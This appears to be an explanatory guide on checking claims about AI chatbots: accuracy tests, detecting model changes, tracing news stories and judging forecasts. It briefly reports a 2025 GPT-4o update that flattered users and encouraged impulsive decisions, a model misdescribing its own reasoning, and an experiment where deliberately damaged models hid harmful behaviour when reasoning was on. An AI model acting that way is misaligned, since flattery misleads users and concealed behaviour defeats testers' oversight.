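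In the BBC's own figures, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one. Some of the improvement may reflect easier questions. The organisers had to choose the new questions further in advance, so they included fewer about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants.

Companies have since replaced the products in both studies many times. Nobody seems to have repeated either study exactly in 2026, but other groups have run similar tests. The one closest to the EBU's tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that many of the chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, with the weakest results in Hindi. They did worse without answer options, and much worse when a question contained a subtle false assumption.

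In August, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

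These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the error rate has fallen from 45% to below 10%. The new tests used different questions and pass marks, and a model that picks the right option could still fail the EBU's check on sources.

### What a small test can miss

The volunteer's 60 questions came from people who contacted an advice centre. These people may have more complicated problems than other renters and may describe them in more detail, so the results could understate or overstate how well the model answers renters in general. The questions also cover only one state, so someone in Melbourne would need a new answer key.

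Rare failures are harder to find. If one question in 500 leads to a dangerous answer, a test with 60 different questions has about an 11% chance of including such a question. A tester worried about a particular danger can write questions aimed at it, but should report those results separately, because they show how the chatbot behaves under pressure, not how often renters will encounter the problem.

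A single screenshot is weak evidence because it shows at most that an answer appeared once, and it may hide earlier messages that led the chatbot to it. If a chatbot fails on a question 1% of the time, someone who asks it 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and can then post only that one. Full transcripts of every attempt let readers see how often the chatbot fails.

A chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text, and it may have little to do with the cause. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A chatbot can also be wrong about its own version or its access to the web,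 so the product's settings and the company's documentation are better sources for these details.

### Publish the results

The volunteer should publish every question used, the official answer with its legal source, every response, both graders' marks and the settings. Readers can then challenge individual grades, and another group can repeat the work. The write-up should include refusals and technical errors, and explain any departure from the original plan. Once the questions are online, they may end up in training data, so it is worth keeping some equally difficult questions unpublished for a later test.

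A fair summary might read: "The free version of A answered 49 of 60 common questions correctly and B answered 40. The difference could be due to chance." These results would not support a headline calling A the best chatbot for renters.

### Terms of use and legal protection

Typing ordinary questions into a chatbot and publishing the answers rarely causes trouble, but automating the process is more likely to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both prohibited using a script to collect answers from the chat product in their consumer terms, which is another reason to use the API for a large test. Testers should read the current terms before they start and keep a copy.

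Researchers who try to provoke dangerous answers take a bigger risk, because the company may mistake them for criminals and suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the paper suggests letting independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, and giving people whose accounts are suspended a proper appeal. That seems workable for academics, but a lone volunteer or a small newspaper would have to rely on the appeal.

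Testers have limited legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. A company can still sue a tester or close their account, and testing a chatbot for bias or bad legal advice may not count as security research. Testers outside the US should check their own country's law before they attempt anything beyond ordinary use.

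### How to report a flaw

A useful report lets the company reproduce the problem. It includes the product and version, the date, the exact prompt, the full answer, how many times the tester tried the prompt, how many times the problem occurred, and who could be harmed. For example, the volunteer might write that in four of five new conversations, B told renters to leave on the date in an invalid notice, and cite the section of the law that contradicts that advice.

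Companies usually have a feedback button for wrong answers and a separate contact for security flaws. Programmes that pay people for finding security flaws often exclude wrong answers, so it helps to check which channel applies. A tester who comes across something like another user's private messages should stop, save only what they need to describe the problem, and report it privately so that the company can fix it before anyone exploits it. But if a model gives bad tenancy advice, publicising the error helps renters avoid it, so the volunteer can tell the company, the tenants' union and the public on the same day.

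The same flaw may affect products from several companies, particularly if they use the same model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard report form and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Without a shared system, the volunteer has to contact each company separately and ask what it has changed.

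## How can users tell whether a model has changed?

The Sydney volunteer found that chatbot A answered 49 of 60 tenancy questions correctly, but that score describes one product during one week. The company can change the product the next day without renaming it, and the old score may then no longer apply.

### What can change behind a name

A developer can train a released model further, which changes its parameters (weights). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each involving more training. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced changes meant to make that model more reliable with facts and its answers more focused, but the model kept its name. OpenAI also made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users, so a July test of free ChatGPT was out of date.

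A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by rewriting its standing instructions, adding a filter, shortening its reasoning or sending some requests to another model. Or it can store the weights in a less precise number format, which engineers call quantisation. Rounding a weight from 0.3172 to 0.32 saves memory, but it slightly changes the probabilities from which the model picks each word. Sometimes the behaviour changes by accident, because the software or hardware that runs the model develops a fault.

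### What a snapshot fixes

Someone who requests a snapshot through the API should get the same weights each time. The software and machines that run the model can still change, and so can the instructions and filters in the chat product.

Developers can point some model names in an API at newer versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Testers should therefore record the full dated name of the version they test.

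Snapshots also expire, which makes older results hard to repeat. In 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. Developers' published figures for older models can change too. In an early system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. A small mismatch between two cards is therefore not a sign of dishonesty.

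### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Many users thought GPT-4 had changed, and a study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests unedited fell from 52% to 10%.

Most of the June failures occurred because the model had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the researchers had counted this against the model without checking whether the code itself was right. A later version of the study includes that check. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. This 18-point improvement could be chance, since it amounts to nine problems out of 50 and the simple margin of error is about 19 points.

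The critics also found that the mathematics test, which asked whether a number was prime, had originally used only prime numbers. When they tried 500 numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Chen and colleagues now report results for an even mix of both kinds, on which accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version had stopped following the instruction to work step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The March version may have done so much worse on the critics' test because they left out numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise as not prime.

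GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal, but the study is poor evidence that the model lost any ability. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The change still mattered to any business whose software expected bare code and stopped working when the formatting marks appeared.

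### The flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The volunteer's tenancy test would probably have missed the change too, since it checks whether the chatbot states the notice period correctly, and a chatbot can do that and still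 praise a renter's terrible plan.

### Same model, worse answers

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that ran Claude made its answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one fault, introduced on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a bug in the software that helps choose each word.

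Some users noticed nothing wrong, but about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. For customers using Sonnet 4 through Amazon's service, the share of misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18%. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

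Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces two months of complaints to three changes:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 10 April |
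| 16 April | New instructions told the model to keep its messages very short | 20 April |

The company had told users about the first change in the product, but most of them kept the new default. Weeks of testing found no harm from the third change, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test.

Anthropic says the API was unaffected. By that account, users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but Anthropic had not weakened the model itself. Willison (2026) agreed that the complaints had a real basis and that the models were not to blame. A customer who had saved some API answers from February could have checked Anthropic's claim independently by repeating the same requests in April.

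### Rerun the same questions

The simplest way to detect a change is to keep a fixed set of questions, ask them again later with the same settings, and compare the answers one by one. An overall score can hide many of the changes. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong, with 4.0% going from wrong to right.

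Some answers will change even if the model hasn't, so the tester first needs to know how often the same version gives different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey on GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of its answers changed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The change between versions was far too large for randomness to explain.

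Suppose the Sydney volunteer asks chatbot A the 60 questions again after three months, and its score falls from 49 to 45. It now gets seven questions wrong that it previously got right, and three right that it previously got wrong. The sign test gives p = 0.34, so this is weak evidence of a decline. If two runs in the original week had differed on eight questions, ten differences now would not be unusual. The volunteer should also check that the answer key is still up to date.

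Testing a model regularly helps show when it changed. *ChatLog* (2023) describes repeated tests of ChatGPT in which results shifted between March and April and again between June and July, but were stable in between. The score on one reading test dropped from 58.07% to 48.20% in the first shift. A sudden change followed by a stable period suggests an update, because without one, scores would usually rise and fall by chance from one test to the next.

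Test settings need as much care as test questions. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether his tests would detect the effect. One could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers seemed no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The experiment used small models that were deliberately damaged, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates have hidden effects, but it is a good reason to repeat a test at every reasoning setting people use.

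### Compare the spread of answers

A tester can also look for a change without grading the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects many answers to the same prompts from two sources and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. One source might be a company that sells access to Meta's Llama, and the other a trusted copy of the weights Meta published.

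The test counts how many tokens match, position by position, in pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 places on average, two from the company also match in 20, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the company in only 17. The test adds the two within-source averages and subtracts twice the average between sources, which gives 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, the result would be close to zero. To check whether 6 is unusually high, a computer can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random piles and redo the calculation. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the test reports a difference.

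With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantisation or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) 77.4% of the time. It detected the mildest form of quantisation much less often. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services offering four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven (35%) failed, meaning that their answers differed from those of Meta's weights. At the 5% level, only one or two of 31 faithful services should fail by chance, so most of these differences were probably real. They don't prove that anyone cheated, since a wrong setting could have the same effect. But some of the services were further from the original than a different model would have been.

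Later work has made the method look less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. A dishonest company could also make the substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The study measured large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable company, apparently because they ran on different software. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the company questions before accusing it of anything.

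*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues. The auditor gets one answer to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probabilities the trusted copy assigns. If the service is running the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because it requires running the model and reading its probabilities. For a closed model, the practical option is to compare today's answers with a saved set from the same API. That can reveal a change, but not whether the first set came from the model the company advertised.

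### How many alarms are false?

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Someone who runs it every day for 30 days should expect 1.5 false alarms (30 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Testing ten subjects separately each day raises the expected number of false alarms to 15.

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests and raise an alarm only if p is below about 0.0017. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the month to about 5%, but the test will miss more small changes. Another is to repeat the test the next day with new answers and act only if both tests raise an alarm. A lasting change will keep triggering the test. Two false alarms in a row should happen only about once every 400 days.

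That calculation assumes the daily results are independent. If the tester compares each day's answers with the same small set of original answers, and that set happened to be unusual, the same false alarm can recur for weeks. Collecting the original answers over several days makes this less likely.

Waiting for a second alarm also works badly for intermittent faults. When Anthropic's fault affected 0.8% of requests, a user sending 60 separate requests had about a 62% chance of never encountering it (0.992⁶⁰).

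### What are users' complaints worth?

Anthropic began both investigations in response to user complaints about problems its own tests had missed. Millions of people try far more tasks than any test suite contains, and some of their observations are strong evidence on their own, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, which are hard to explain by chance.

A general feeling of decline is much weaker evidence. People notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it, and they rarely post about an ordinary day. If a million people use a product and 1% have an unlucky week, 10,000 people have reason to complain even though the product hasn't changed. In both cases, Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Users can also miss a real problem or even reward it. OpenAI thinks that training GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up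 and thumbs-down ratings probably made the flattery worse.

Users also can't easily identify the cause. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that difficult tasks suddenly began returning poor answers almost instantly. The user mentions other people's claims that ChatGPT was sending GPT-5.6 Sol requests to a smaller model, but acknowledges being unable to verify them. The speed suggests that the model was doing less reasoning. A smaller model could explain that, but so could a lower effort setting or a fault.

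Someone who suspects a change can first check the model menu and effort setting, then the company's release notes and status page. Anthropic reported on the September faults on its status page, under the heading *Model output quality* (2025), before it published the full explanation. If there is no announcement, the user can rerun saved questions in new conversations and through the API. If the answers are worse only in the chat product, the cause is most likely its instructions, settings or routing. If a dated snapshot has also got worse at the same settings, the company may have a fault in its systems, and the saved answers will help the company find it.

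## How can a news story or viral claim be checked?

Most people hear that a chatbot has got worse, or that AI has solved a famous problem, from a news story or a shared post. Each retelling can drop a condition or make the claim a little stronger. Finding the original claim usually takes a few minutes and needs no technical knowledge.

### What does the story rest on?

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
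|---|---|---|
| Documents | What somebody wrote, and when | Whether it was true, and whether anyone acted on it |
| A named witness | What that person saw or did | Anything the person's job didn't let them see |
| Anonymous sources | That people the reporter trusted gave this account | Who they are, what they want and how many colleagues agree |
| The reporter's own test | What the product did that day | How often it does the same for other people |
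| A company briefing | The company's position | Whether an outsider with the same facts would agree |

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked rulebook that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. A reporter would still need chat logs or tests to learn how often the chatbots had such conversations.

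Court exhibits are harder to fake than leaks, because the other side can challenge them and a judge can punish forgery. But lawyers choose the exhibits that help their case, and reporters choose the most striking of those. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites a slide from "several years ago" that came out in litigation. It described Anthropic's vision for the world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." The slide is good evidence that somebody wrote those words in a company presentation, but weak evidence of company policy, since the author may have been joking or may have persuaded nobody. Mills links to a picture of the slide on X. The court filing would be a better source, because it may identify the author and include the slides on either side.

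One way to check a whistleblower's claim is to ask what the person was in a position to see. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee under oath that Meta's Llama model had helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". She had left the company in 2017, about six years before the first Llama model came out, so she did not witness this herself. Part of the claim can be checked without her testimony, because DeepSeek has openly released models built on Llama, but those releases don't show that Llama helped DeepSeek create its main model.

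Anonymous sources are most convincing when the reporter explains how the sources know what they claim and the company's reply confirms part of it. Both happened when Reuters reported on evaluators' publication rights.

### Who supplies the news?

Companies supply a lot of the material in news about AI. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute, a research centre in Oxford, studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study covers one country and predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may be quite different now. Readers can still count the sources in a single story, which is close to a press release if everyone quoted works for the company or invests in it.

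Critics can have interests too. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes the distrust that followed when four leading companies endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Opponents said a pause would protect the leading companies' position. Some of those opponents favour cheaper models that anyone can download, and a pause might lead governments to restrict those models. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff and accept free use of those companies' models. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but a story that quotes both a company and its rival may still lack a neutral source.

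Companies also influence when stories appear. Under an embargo, a company gives reporters an announcement early if they agree not to publish before a set time. Reporters can use the extra time to read the material carefully and call outside experts. But the company chooses who gets the early copy, so reporters who depend on that access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Many stories then appear at once, based on the same material, before outsiders have tried the product, so a story published a week later is often more useful.

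Printed corrections are a limited guide to an outlet's accuracy. For a study published in 2007, the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked people named in articles from ten American daily newspapers to identify factual errors. The papers had corrected fewer than 2% of the faulty articles. The study was not about AI, but it is a good reason to trust an outlet that sometimes prints corrections more than one that never does.

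### Five steps for tracing a claim

1. Find the first source by following links until you reach a page that doesn't depend on another. Ten articles about one post are still one source.

2. Read how the source got its result, especially whom it asked, what it counted and what it treated as a success.

3. Put the original sentence beside the headline and look for changes. "Some" may have become "most", or a prediction may have become a recommendation.

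4. Look for a reply from the people the claim is about, and from someone who knows the subject and has nothing to sell.

5. Check the date of the evidence as well as the date of the story.

### Do 95% of company AI pilots fail?

On 18 August 2025, Estrada (2025) reported in *MIT report*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The news alarmed technology investors. Three days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) explained that the market had treated the MIT research as a verdict on AI as a whole, which wasn't exactly what the research had found.

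The first source is *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Its researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. beSpacific's *MIT report* has the same numbers because it quotes Fortune, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

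The report's own figures don't support the headline. For AI tools built for a particular task, they work out like this for every 100 organisations:

| Stage reached | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Never ran a pilot | 80 |
| Ran a pilot without reaching successful use | 15 |
| Reached successful use | 5 |

The 95 "failures" include 80 organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, five succeeded. That is a failure rate of 75%, though some of the other 15 may not have finished. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report found that 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had put the tool into use, so four out of five pilots succeeded. Most people would think the headline about "generative AI pilots" covered these chatbots too.

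Comparing the wording shows that the confusion began in the report. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), the report concluded that 95% of *organisations* were getting no return. But the same article quotes the report as saying that 5% of *pilots* were "extracting millions in value". Fortune described the successful 5% as achieving rapid revenue growth. A pilot that saved a company $200,000 a year would miss the last two of these three standards, yet few managers would call it a failure.

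The sample is also small. If the 5% came from the interviews alone, it would mean two or three organisations out of 52. The researchers relied on what people told them, not company accounts, and warned that the figures were only "directionally accurate". They also had an interest in the findings, since NANDA develops technology for AI agents and the report recommends moving to tools that remember and learn.

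A fair version of the claim would be that few organisations in a small sample from the first half of 2025 reported lasting gains from custom AI tools. That was useful to know at the time, but it is almost no help in judging pilots in late 2026, when the models are far more capable.

### Did GPT-5 solve ten Erdős problems?

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

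Bloom's reply explained how those two phrases differ. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he said that "open" on his site meant only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

Bloom's reply also changed as it spread. eWeek and Slashdot quote Bloom as calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", while The Decoder's version is "a dramatic misinterpretation", which sounds more like an innocent mistake. Some critics also went too far. In her Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Parmy Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". But Weil, not the model, made the false claim of novelty, and the model did useful library work in finding ten papers that the keeper of the list had missed.

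This episode is now outdated as evidence that AI can't do original mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model has since resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Epoch AI also asked Bloom to choose 68 unsolved problems that he considered both important and hard. With one attempt and $300 of computing per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other leading models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total.

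Astra had to write these proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so there is little room for another argument about what "solved" means. The cost is easier to misreport, because the successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but computing for all the attempts, including failures, cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Companies often announce a solution without disclosing how many attempts failed.

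A correct story can also go out of date within a day. On 20 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) reported that no independent mathematician had publicly verified Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines of code. Two tools confirmed that the code stated the right theorem, and several independent programs checked the proof.

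Scientific American updated its own story that day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the story with "proves" in the headline and "claims-to-prove" in the web address. Web addresses often preserve an older headline, so comparing the two is a quick way to see whether an outlet has changed its wording.

### Quotation, paraphrase and inference

Tracing a claim sometimes leads back to two parties who each stand by their account. On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios ran the story by Mills that mentions the "god in a box" slide, under the headline "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its reporting.

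A reader can start checking the story by sorting its sentences into quotes, Mills's paraphrases, and the conclusions she or her sources drew from what people said.

The quotations are the best-supported part. In February, Amodei told the New York Times about "life-critical, safety-critical cases" where "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even though people may make worse decisions than AI would. Mills included both quotations and linked to several of the interviews, so anyone can hear what came before and after.

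Some of the paraphrases are stronger than the quotations support. Near the top, Mills writes that Amodei has said AI "should oversee research", but the 2024 quotation she gives in support is a prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will be "ordering humans" or other AI systems around. He could predict this without recommending it. Similarly, she writes that he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, which doesn't show that he endorsed it.

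The headline's phrase about free will is an inference. Mills writes that critics argue letting AI make some decisions would start a slide towards losing free will, but the headline presents surrendering free will as the subject of the dispute. The link between Anthropic and its rivals' remarks is also partly an inference. Meta's Alexandr Wang opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, but Mills acknowledges that neither had named Anthropic. Both men run or help run companies that compete with Anthropic.

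The anonymous sources said that a consensus had developed "among some employees" that humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei's reply doesn't contradict this, because he was describing his own views. An outsider can't tell whether "some" means ten people or a thousand, though the story's opening calls it a "common view" inside the company. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the few people who spoke on the record, called the view extremely common "in AI safety circles", which extend well beyond Anthropic.

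Amodei's denial should be checked too. He rejected the idea of AI governing people, but *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also called letting AI drive cars or design drugs "clearly desirable in many cases". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. The two accounts are mostly compatible. He favours giving AI some dangerous decisions that people now make, but opposes giving it political power. The headline blurs that distinction, and his reply does not make clear where he would draw the line.

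Amodei accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. Both men sell competing products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison of what the products let users control.

### Summaries by commentators and chatbots

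A good commentator saves readers hours, especially with a system card that runs to hundreds of pages. But the commentator decides what to leave out, and opinions can be hard to separate from facts. Summaries that link each point to its source, as Torres does for the Riemann proof, are much easier to check. Important figures are worth checking at the source, because a mistake in a popular summary will soon appear in several others.

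Chatbots can overstate how widely a study's findings apply when they summarise it. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, "the drug helped patients in this trial" might become "the drug helps patients". Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models did so even when asked to be accurate.

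News stories often reported that AI summaries were five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise. The researchers' figure was an *odds ratio* of 4.85, and odds are different from probabilities. If people overgeneralise in 20% of summaries, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or a probability of 55%. AI summaries would then be less than three times as likely to overgeneralise, which is still a big difference. The models tested are now old, so the rates may have changed in either direction. Readers can catch much of the overgeneralising by asking a chatbot to quote the exact sentence behind each conclusion, then searching for that sentence in the original.

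### Judging commentators by their forecasts

Commentators also make predictions, which can be compared with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

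Some of the largest forecasting misses were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions worth $1 million each that include the Riemann hypothesis.

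Todd published his own errors, which counts in his favour, but he also chose which forecasts to include and judged some loosely worded ones himself. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so a finding that progress beat expectations supports his side of a long-running debate. However, he and most other forecasters expected little change by now in employment or national income, where effects are slower to appear, and by his account they were right.

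Other scorers reached different verdicts by choosing different forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mixed:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
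| Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Their revenue forecasts were far too low, which agrees with Todd's results.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions, of which one came true. But it picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, and grades them only as hits or misses. One of its misses is Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In March of that year he had expected this within three to six months. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. If so, his forecast came true at his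 own company about a year late, which is very different from being wrong altogether. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what AI leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

Forecasts that come with probabilities are easier to score fairly. One common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. It did, so he scores (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, which is very poor. But events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, so one bad score is weak evidence that he forecasts badly.

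People also tend to be too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

It takes dozens of forecasts to tell skill from luck, and more when they concern the same subject. Someone who misjudges the overall pace of AI will get many questions wrong in the same direction. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and in the other two he expected slower progress than occurred.

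## What do incident reports show?

Many of the most alarming news stories about AI start with an incident report, which describes something a model did, or nearly did, to real people or systems. One reliable report shows that an event is possible, but a rising number of reports is much harder to interpret because each source has its own rules for what to include.

### Who decides what counts?

| Source | What gets in | What tends to stay out |
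|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures | What a company finds in its records and decides to publish | Anything it misses or keeps private |
| Regulators | Events that meet a legal definition | Events below the threshold, and often the reports themselves |
| Courts | Disputes in which someone sues or a prosecutor brings charges | Harms that nobody takes to court |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses involving AI, backed by a public report | Events nobody has written about or submitted |
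| OECD monitor | Events that software finds in news articles | Events the press ignored |

Anyone can submit a report to the non-profit AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm. A lawsuit usually begins with one side's allegations, so readers should check whether a court has ruled on them.

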